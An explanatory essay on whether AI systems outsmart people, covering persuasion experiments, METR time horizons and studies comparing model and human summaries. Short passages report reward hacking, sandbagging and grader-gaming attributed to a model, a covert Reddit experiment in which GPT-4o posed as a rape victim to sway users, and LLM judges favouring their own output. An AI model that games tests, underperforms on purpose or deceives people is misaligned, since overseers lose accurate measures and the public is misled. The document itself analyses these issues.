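# Can AI systems outsmart people? Evidence from summarising, persuasion and deception

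## What it means to outsmart a person, and how it is measured

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can outsmart people, and the two sides rely on different evidence. The debate concerns language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Sceptics point to the mistakes these models make when they summarise documents, and argue that a system that garbles a report cannot outwit the people who wrote it. Their opponents point to experiments in which models changed more minds than expert debaters did and raised more money than professional canvassers (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*).

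Both sets of findings can be true, because "outsmart" covers several abilities. Researchers can test at least four claims separately:

- The model does a mental task better than a person does.
- The model changes a person's mind more than another person would.
- The model makes a person believe something false.
- The model gets its way against someone who is free to ignore it or to resist.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model can find a fault that a programmer missed and still fail to persuade anyone. A persuader can succeed using only true statements, and a clumsy lie can work on a listener who has no reason to check it. Getting one's way depends on the other person listening, which participants in an experiment do because researchers pay them. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is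 easier than getting someone's attention.

Garbled summaries are evidence about how well models do one mental task. A model that writes them could still change people's minds, since a listener in conversation rarely has the source document to check.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether the content is true or false. For example, a model persuades when it lays out the evidence against a conspiracy theory and a believer becomes less certain of the theory.

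Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement through deception, pressure or hidden intent. For example, a shopping assistant might keep reminding a hesitant customer that an offer ends tonight, without ever mentioning that its operator earns a commission. This is manipulation even if the offer does end tonight.

Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, about the subject or about who is speaking, in pursuit of a goal. In a case Linch describes, researchers in Zurich covertly ran Reddit accounts using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor while trying to change other users' minds. The goal may be the operator's rather than the model's. A model that misstates a report's main finding also leaves its reader with a false belief, but this is an error rather than deception unless the misstatement serves a goal.

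Simon uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, while Linch also includes deception and capturing attention. The Reddit experiment is therefore evidence of persuasive power under Linch's definition, but of manipulation under Simon's.

A model can also mislead the people who build and test it. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as by tampering with the scoring program. In sandbagging, it performs worse on a test than it could. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi warns users about both behaviours in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. He adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

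Gaming a grader and fooling the public are different tasks, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Developers can run the same model thousands of times and compare the results, whereas a stranger online may see a single message and not know that a machine wrote it. Sandbagging matters for both, because if a model deliberately underperforms on a test of deception, its testers will underestimate how well it could deceive the public.

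### Benchmarks, baselines and control groups

Researchers measure how well a model does mental tasks with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* likens benchmarks to standardised exams, with summarising among the subjects. To tell whether a model outdoes people, researchers also need a human baseline, a group of people whose performance they compare with the model's. The result depends on those people's skill, pay and preparation, so the same model may beat hurried amateurs and lose to specialists on identical questions.

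Persuasion experiments also need a control group that gets no persuasive message. Suppose listeners rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and the average rises from 40 to 52 after they talk to a model. In the control group, it rises from 40 to 42 over the same period. The effect of the conversation is the difference between the two rises, 10 points. Simon reports an average effect of about that size from a large British study of political conversations with chatbots. He compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

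Percentage points are easy to confuse with per cent. If a human persuader moves listeners by 8 points and a model moves them by 10, the model's lead is 2 percentage points, or 25 per cent, and a journalist could truthfully report either.

A control group is enough to test whether a model persuades, but testing whether it persuades better than a person would requires human persuaders working under the same conditions. Linch notes that a 2024 experiment, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, had no human persuaders. It is therefore evidence that the model can change minds, but only indirect evidence about whether it does so better than people.

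### Succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably

How often a model succeeds matters as much as whether it can succeed at all, because different uses require different success rates. A fraudster who sends ten thousand messages needs only a few to work, but someone who has a model handle a single negotiation, or who reads its summaries without checking them, needs it to succeed nearly every time.

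The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task, has reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length in human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both describe how hard a task is rather than how long the model works. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than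 people.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. The 80% horizon was only 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Sceptics emphasise this gap. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability, and he asks for figures at 95% or 99%.

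A rough calculation suggests how long a task could be for the success rate to reach 95%. METR's curve is logistic, and if it passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 4 hours, the odds of success are 16/*t*, where *t* is the length of the task in hours. That gives even odds at 16 hours and four to one at 4 hours. A 95% success rate means odds of nineteen to one, which corresponds to a task of about 50 minutes.

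However, the calculation is fragile. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Even the published 50% figures have wide margins of error. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

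A 50% success rate can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks are in which group can rely on the model more than the average suggests.

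A stricter scoring rule gives credit for a question only when every attempt succeeds. According to OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. A model with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would get all five right on only about a third of the questions.

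Success rates fall again when the work is less tidy than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, completed 23% of internal tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. Some of the gap between these times and 4 hours arises because METR times professionals who have no background on a task, and an insider might finish up to ten times faster. Naam thinks this still leaves much of the gap unexplained.

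A long time horizon is also evidence for only one of the four claims, that a model is skilled at mental tasks. It does not show that the model can change a mind, deceive anyone or beat an opponent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of its tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update to its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found models weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

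### Strong at some tasks, weak at others

Errors in summaries are not good evidence that AI systems are weak in general. Claude Mythos Preview had about an even chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a professional two working days. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This is a commentator's account, and Alpoge shared in the work, but if the proof stands, very few mathematicians have done anything comparable. The persuasion experiments against professionals are also evidence against general weakness.

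Models from the same months do badly at work that sounds much easier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. However, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Even within OpenAI's research, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

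Because ability is this uneven, a garbled summary is good evidence of how well a model summarises but poor evidence of its other abilities. A mathematical proof is equally poor evidence that the same model can summarise a report.

### Earlier claims of "superhuman" performance

Claims that models outdo people at language are older than ChatGPT. Around 2020, researchers ranked systems on benchmarks of language understanding such as SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension on Wikipedia articles. The top systems passed the human scores, and some people declared the tasks solved. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where those human scores came from. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

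On SuperGLUE the best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten tasks. But on almost all of the tasks, the systems answered every question while people answered only a sample, which for one set of yes-or-no questions was 3% of the total. Pay was uneven and sometimes very low. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour on average, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the systems' lead there. For the second version of SQuAD, the researchers asked workers to spend one minute on each question.

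Some of the answer keys were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A careful reader who answers "false" loses a mark, while a system that has learned statistical patterns from thousands of similar questions may get the mark without understanding the passage.

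The published margins could not show whether people or AI systems would win a fair contest. "Superhuman" meant "better than these workers, on this sample, at this rate of pay". The winners were also specialised systems that developers had tuned for the tests. By contrast, the early ChatGPT scored 58 on a task about cause and effect where the human baseline was 100.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Whether he was right depends on which people the model has to beat. Linch distinguishes between the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best persuaders alive (such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion) and a level beyond all of them. He places the models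 of September 2026 between the median person and the median professional, because their effects outside the laboratory look small. On that scale Altman's forecast has not yet come true, but someone who accepted expert debaters in a chat of 8 to 15 minutes as the baseline could say that it has.

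## Model summaries rated against human summaries

Results for summaries also depend on the choice of human baseline and the scoring method. Since 2023, some researchers have concluded that models summarise as well as people, while others still rate people clearly higher. They often disagree because they measure different things. A summary can read smoothly but leave out the main finding, or cover everything but get a number wrong.

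### Counting shared words

The standard automatic score, ROUGE, measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference, which is a summary of the same document that a person has already written. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Suppose the reference is "The drug did not cut deaths" and a model writes "The drug did cut deaths":

- Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, here 5 out of 5.
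- Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's summary, here 5 out of 6.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (1 × 0.83) / (1 + 0.83), or 0.91.

The model's summary is false, yet it scores 0.91 out of 1. The faithful summary "Mortality was no lower" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. On ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, the false summary still scores 0.67 and the faithful one 0.

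BERTScore, a more recent measure, compares meanings rather than spellings, so it can give a summary some credit for using "mortality" where the reference has "deaths". But both ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary only with the reference, not with the original document. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) point out in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that a summary that repeats its reference word for word gets a perfect ROUGE score, whether or not it is faithful to the document.

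Summaries that are closer to the reference summary can be less faithful to the source. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared twelve ways of producing summaries with OpenAI models. Methods with higher BERTScores, which measure similarity to the reference, tended to have lower AlignScores, an automatic estimate of how well the source supports a summary (the correlation was −0.69).

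The result also depends on who wrote the reference. In *Not too long do read* (2025), human summaries of scientific papers scored higher on ROUGE than the models' when the references were other summaries by researchers, but lowest when the references were the papers' own abstracts. The human writers had reworded the material more, and may have drawn on the full papers rather than the abstracts alone.

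### Asking readers

Researchers can avoid using reference summaries by asking people which summary they prefer. This is quick, but readers may respond to things other than quality. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose between an abstract written by a person, one edited by a model and one generated by a model. Overall, 45% chose the edited abstract, and 27–28% chose each of the others. Most of the edited abstract's lead came from participants who knew how each abstract had been produced, 55% of whom chose it. Careful researchers therefore don't tell readers how each summary was produced, and they shuffle the order.

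Even then, an overall preference does not show why readers preferred a summary. Many studies instead collect separate ratings of informativeness (whether it covers the key points), faithfulness, coherence (whether it reads well) and conciseness. A summary can do well on three of these and fail the fourth. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, describe a chat in which Robert offers to collect some balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. A small model's summary had Robert providing the address. The sentence is short and clear, and a reader who hadn't seen the chat would have no reason to doubt it.

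### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of other models. Yuan and Zhang's results give reason for caution about using one to rate faithfulness. They had twelve systems (GPT-4.1 with nine kinds of prompt, plus three reasoning models) summarise 800 documents from eight datasets. A GPT-based judge called G-Eval scored the summaries from 1 to 5. Two PhD students also scored summaries by five of the systems on three of the datasets, using the same criteria.

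The judge's average faithfulness scores for the five systems ranged from 4.96 to 4.99, while the students' ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. The judge's averages cover all eight datasets, but they hardly change when limited to the three that the students rated.

The panel had only two students, and they may have been harsh. Harshness alone would not explain why their ranking differed from the judge's, because it would lower every score and leave the order the same. The students rated GPT-5 well above a method in which GPT-4.1 first picks out key sentences and then writes from them (4.42 against 3.98), while the judge rated that method slightly higher than GPT-5. The judge also scored the method's completeness far too generously, at about 4.7 against the students' 2.77, but it was not lenient about everything and gave another method only 1.93 for completeness on a set of news stories.

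LLM judges have other known biases. They may favour whichever summary comes first, give high scores to fluent but generic text, and rate their own output above that of other models.

### Checking one claim at a time

A more detailed method splits a summary into separate claims and checks each one against evidence. For example, "The trial enrolled 400 Norwegians and found that the drug halved deaths" claims that 400 people enrolled, that they were Norwegian, and that the drug halved deaths. If the evidence supports only the first two claims, the summary scores 2/3.

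Unlike an overall rating, this shows where the errors are. However, a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong death rate, and omissions don't lower it at all. A summary that said only "The trial enrolled 400 Norwegians" would score a perfect 1 if that were correct. A language model usually does both the splitting and the checking, so the biases of LLM judges can affect the score too.

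### The claim that models had caught up

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) say that the claim that models had solved summarisation came largely from two earlier studies. In one of these, *Summarization is (almost) dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) asked people to compare human summaries with those of models given no examples or special training for the task. People preferred the models' summaries, and Pu and colleagues concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

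Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how well models summarise news articles, and found that training a model to follow instructions made a large difference. They also had professional freelancers write new reference summaries. Raters judged the best models' summaries broadly comparable to the freelancers'.

The freelancers matter because the reference summaries in well-known datasets are often poor. Huang and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which reviewers preferred model summaries to these references, and they interpret this as a sign of poor references rather than good models.

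In one of Yuan and Zhang's examples, an article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommends 2–3 inches for cooking but says pieces for eating raw can be longer. Yuan and Zhang mark a model's summary as wrong because it gives 2–3 inches for all purposes, although the human reference summary does the same.

### *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*

Liu and colleagues set out to test whether the models of 2026 had really caught up. Between March and May they collected summaries from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The documents came from five datasets:

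| Dataset | Documents | Human summaries | Documents rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | 300 |
| SciNews | Scientific papers | News articles for general readers | 300 |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | One combined summary | 200 |
| VISTA | Videos of academic talks | Abstracts of the papers | 300 |
| EurLexSum | EU legal documents in 24 languages | Official summaries | 720 |

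Liu and colleagues recruited online workers as raters. One expert in each field scored 20 sample documents, and applicants had to score the same documents similarly to qualify. Of 787 applicants, 167 passed. Three of them then assessed each document. They saw the source with all six summaries in random order, and did not know that a person had written one of the six. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked the six from worst to best.

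The raters ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% would be a tie. GPT-5.4 came closest to a tie. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries. On conciseness, the gap between human and model summaries was not statistically significant for four of the five models.

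The human summaries also used a wider vocabulary, compressed the source more and rearranged it more freely than the models' summaries, which tended to follow the source's order. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' simpler sentences make their text seem fluent. Fluency may also help a model persuade people.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured models because an overall preference mixes up fluency with content. This is plausible, but their own experiment does not test it. Their raters' overall rankings favoured the human summaries too. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness first may have made the raters pay more attention to content. Testing this would require a second group to rank the same summaries without scoring them first.

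#### What the LLM judges found

Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise on more than 11,000 documents with the five models as judges, excluding each model's judgments of its own summaries. The models chose the human summary even more often than people had, between 70% and 95% of the time. They agreed with the human raters on 72% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model and the quality being rated.

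These judges were more useful than Yuan and Zhang's, perhaps because they were newer models or because they had to rank six summaries side by side, which makes it harder to give every summary top marks.

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of letting the judges score their own summaries, which narrowed the human lead over every model on both informativeness and faithfulness. On faithfulness, the lead over Claude fell from 0.49 points to 0.26. Claude was one of five judges, so a shift of 0.23 in the average means that it rated its own summaries about 1.15 points more favourably than the other judges did, a large bias on a scale from 1 to 5.

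For GPT-5.4, the bias turned a narrow human lead on coherence and conciseness into a narrow lead for the model. Liu and colleagues conclude from such reversals that self-preference shows up mainly in judgements of style, but in their data it appears to be strongest in judgements of faithfulness. On average, self-scoring shifted the gap by 0.14 points on faithfulness, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 on the other three qualities. Human summaries kept their lead on faithfulness only because it was larger to begin with.

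This also affects their count of errors in AI-written abstracts. As a demonstration, they asked all five models to write an abstract of the paper, and found eight errors, at least one in each abstract. Most are clear-cut. Claude, for instance, counted eight measures of language where the paper has seven, and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. But they also marked Gemini wrong for writing that self-scoring mainly inflates ratings of informativeness and faithfulness rather than coherence and conciseness. That claim contradicts the paper's text, but on faithfulness it is closer to the paper's data.

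### True statements that the source does not contain

Some earlier studies found models' summaries more factually consistent than human ones. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because those studies checked summaries only against the source document.

A journalist writing about a paper on a new malaria vaccine might help readers by adding that mosquitoes spread the disease. The paper may not mention this because its readers already know it, so a check against the paper alone would count the statement as unsupported, just as it would an invented death toll. According to Liu and colleagues, people who add outside material are more often giving context, while models are more often making things up. If so, this check penalises human writers for adding useful information.

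To test this, they applied four claim-checking methods in two ways. When only the source counted as evidence, the human summaries still scored higher than the model summaries on four of the five datasets, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was SciNews, where the human summaries are news articles and scored 0.69, below all five models, which averaged 0.74. When web evidence also counted, the human score on SciNews rose to about the level of the other datasets. Across all the datasets, the human summaries then scored higher by an average of 0.04 to 0.13.

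Using web evidence could have inflated the human score. The human summaries are public, and Liu and colleagues describe no filter to keep them out of the search results, so a claim from a news article could have been checked against that same article. GPT-5.4 also did all the splitting and checking, and its own summaries were among those compared, but any bias towards them would have put the human writers at a disadvantage. Only the SciNews result depends on the web search. People led on the other four datasets with or without it.

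The check against the source alone measures strict faithfulness, while the check against the web measures whether the summary is true. A lawyer summarising a contract needs strict faithfulness, because an accurate remark about contracts in general would still misrepresent this one, whereas a science journalist needs the summary to be true. Liu and colleagues' human raters used a definition between the two, which allowed widely accepted general knowledge.

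### How well the result holds up

The people who wrote the human summaries had different skills and instructions. Specialists wrote the official summaries of EU law and the abstracts of papers, and someone who writes an abstract knows the research better than anyone who has only watched the talk. The models also had instructions that the human writers never saw, including, on four datasets, an instruction not to add anything from outside the source.

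To deal with this, Liu and colleagues hired 81 online workers to write 120 new summaries, which no model could have seen in training. The workers got the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours for each document, and could not use AI tools. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. On SciNews, for example, the lead on informativeness rose from 0.34 points to 0.43. This is good evidence that the main result was not due to unusually skilled writers or different instructions. But 120 summaries is a small sample, and two hours is far more than most people would spend on a summary at work. A trial by an Australian regulator used another baseline, employees summarising their own organisation's documents.

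It is less clear that the raters could judge very long documents. According to the instructions for CNNSum, a novel may run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters. At 400 characters a minute, reading one that long would take over four hours, not counting the six summaries. Liu and colleagues do not report how long raters spent. The raters agreed more about informativeness for the novels than for any other dataset, which is surprising for the hardest reading task. They may all have read carefully, or they may all have responded to the same visible feature of the summaries, such as how many of the novel's characters and events they mention. Agreement was also high partly because Liu and colleagues removed raters whose scores differed too much from the others'.

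The result for long documents has some independent support. When Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length, the human summaries' lead on informativeness rose from 0.18 points for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest. For the longest papers, the human summaries also scored higher on coherence. But these figures come from LLM judges, which may also have trouble with long texts.

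Better prompting helped the models a little. In a smaller test on 120 documents, the human win rate on informativeness was 75% when the models had a one-sentence instruction, 71% with the main study's detailed instructions, and 66% when the models first listed the most important claims and their evidence. Asking the models to check and revise their drafts reduced the human win rate on faithfulness from 68% to 64%. Liu and colleagues did not combine these techniques or give the models search tools, so the study probably understates what a determined user could achieve.

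### Studies that find models level with experts

Medical researchers have reached more favourable conclusions about models. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared expert summaries of medical research with summaries from three models. The experts' summaries and those from Anthropic's Sonnet did not differ significantly in correctness (9.14 against 9.12), completeness, conciseness or usefulness. Sonnet's summaries lost very few marks for fabricated content, and none for fabricated citations or excessive length.

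The results depended heavily on the model. The experts beat GPT-4o on all four criteria and Llama 3.1 on all but correctness, so a researcher who tested only those two models would have concluded that the experts were well ahead.

A Dutch academic hospital ran a larger comparison in April 2025, using discharge summaries, which are written to tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries, one by a model and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which. They scored each summary out of 15 for completeness, correctness and conciseness combined, and both kinds typically got 14. The models' summaries were less complete but more concise, and about equally correct.

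The models' and doctors' summaries had similar total scores, but both clinician reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries, compared with 85.3% of the models'. In medicine, a few bad summaries can matter more than the average score, and the reviewers rejected nine of the models' summaries, about 3%.

*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries of an international consensus statement on rehabilitation after treatment of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. As the title states, the models and the experts did not differ significantly. The paper also cites earlier work by Van Veen and colleagues, in which doctors who did not know who had written each summary often preferred GPT-4's clinical summaries to those of medical experts. The doctors rated them better for completeness and correctness as well as conciseness,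 so a liking for fluent prose cannot easily explain their preference.

A study can find no significant difference because it was too small to detect one. In the headache study, the experts' summaries scored 8.14 for usefulness and Sonnet's scored 7.34, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A larger study might well have found a significant difference. The Dutch study, which found no significant difference in correctness, is less open to this objection because it was large enough to detect half-point differences in completeness and conciseness.

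These results do not directly contradict those of Liu and colleagues, whose datasets contain no clinical notes. The human baselines also differ, because doctors write discharge summaries as one task among many, whereas editors' synopses and official legal summaries are finished products. The medical studies have the advantage of raters who are qualified to spot clinical errors. The Dutch study and Liu and colleagues both found that the models' summaries left out more than the human ones, but their findings on correctness differ. No experiment has yet compared the same models with both kinds of writer on the same documents.

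All these comparisons predate the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those models may well summarise better, but longer reasoning alone does not guarantee it. When Yuan and Zhang made GPT-5 reason for longer, its AlignScores fell and its ROUGE scores barely changed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, moderate reasoning raised the AlignScore on scientific papers from 0.88 to 0.98, but more reasoning lowered it to 0.75.

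## Errors in the summaries people use

Organisations sometimes test AI summaries on their own documents before deciding whether to use them. In a test that made headlines in 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, compared a model's summaries with those of its own staff. The staff did much better.

### The Australian trial

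Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, ran the trial for ASIC in January and February 2024. It used five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. AWS and ASIC tried several models and chose Llama2-70B, a freely available model from Meta. They asked it to pick out each submission's recommendations, mentions of ASIC and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context. Ten ASIC staff of varying seniority did the same task from similar instructions, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, which reproduces a report by the news site Crikey.

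Five ASIC employees then scored the summaries. AWS did not tell them that a model had written some of them, though three said afterwards that they had suspected it, Information Age (2024) reported. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the model's scored 35. Wright (2024), in *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, gives the scores on three of the five criteria, and subtraction gives the combined score on the other two:

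| Criterion | Model | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency (out of 15) | 10 | 12 |
| Identifying recommendations (out of 15) | 5 | 8 |
| Mentions of ASIC (out of 15) | 5 | 15 |
| Length and references to regulation (out of 30) | 15 | 26 |
| Total (out of 75) | 35 | 61 |

More than a third of the staff's lead over the model comes from finding mentions of ASIC, a task AWS described as notoriously hard for this type of model. Without that criterion, the staff would still have led 46 points to 30. The model's highest score was for coherence.

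These scores measure quality, not the number of errors, and accounts differ on how serious the errors were. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told senators that the model's summary was bland but not misleading, but AWS's draft report recorded misleading information in some summaries. The assessors complained that the model missed central points, emphasised minor ones and added analysis not in the submissions. They generally agreed that using its summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check them.

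Crikey reported in its headline that AI was "worse than humans in every way" at summarising, and Futurism treated the result as a sign that generative AI might have little practical use in most workplaces. One trial of one model cannot support either claim. In its own summary, quoted at length in Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators’ Jobs Easier, For Now*, ASIC warned that the result applied to a single model at one point in time, with prompts written for this kind of inquiry. The team had spent only a week optimising the model and its prompts, and developers released several promising models during the trial.

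The gap between people and AI seems to have narrowed since then. ASIC's staff led by about 35% of the available marks. In Liu and colleagues' study, people led the models of spring 2026 on informativeness and faithfulness by at most 0.51 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 13% of its range. The two tests used different documents and scoring, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how a current model would do on ASIC's submissions.

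ASIC's test was better designed than the headlines suggested, because it compared the model with people who might otherwise do the work. Five submissions is a small sample, but an office with similar work would learn more from a repeat of the test with a current model than from most benchmark scores.

### Answers about the news

Many people now get AI summaries from assistants, which search the web and write an answer with links to their sources. The largest audit of these answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions taken from audiences' real searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

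A total of 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. An accuracy issue was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. They found at least one significant issue of some kind in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor issue in 81%.

The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing or missing context as well as inaccurate ones. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Some answers cited a page that did not support the claim, and others gave no source. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20% of answers, and a serious lack of context affected 14%. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with no more than 24% for any other assistant. All four assistants had similar rates of significant inaccuracy, between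 18% and 22%.

Some of the errors were serious. Several assistants still named Francis as Pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Gemini stated that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, when the new law banned only selling and supplying them. Perplexity's answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and a third that had been altered.

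Some of these errors arise when an assistant finds an unsuitable page and summarises it accurately. Copilot, for example, relied on a BBC article from 2006 to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. In other cases the assistant misread a suitable source. Gemini described American tariffs on "fentanyl-related items", although according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. The audit's headline figures don't separate the two kinds of error, so they are a better measure of the whole product than of a model's ability to summarise a document.

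The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that mix fact with opinion. 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The broadcasters had a stake in the outcome, since they compete with assistants for readers and used their report to call on regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they still knew they were rating AI. However, the broadcasters avoided trick questions and lifted the technical blocks that usually keep assistants away from their articles. Project teams also checked the evidence for every significant issue, which should have removed many false alarms.

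The audit also had no human baseline, which is a more basic limitation. It shows that assistants often mislead readers, but not that they do so more often than a colleague or a hurried reporter would. A person relying on an old article would also give the wrong death toll for an earthquake in Myanmar.

#### Signs of improvement

The BBC had carried out a similar exercise six months earlier. Among the answers that its own journalists rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. With only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the 6-point fall could easily be due to chance, but the 14-point fall is unlikely to be. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the assistants may have improved more than these figures show.

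NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is a more recent test of a narrower problem. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had in fact shelled it, and all the chatbots corrected the premise. On average, they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

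Unlike the 2025 audit, NPR also made a comparison with ordinary search engines. The chatbots did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic". His remark is a guess at how well people do, not a measurement, but it suggests that getting one in four wrong may not be poor by human standards.

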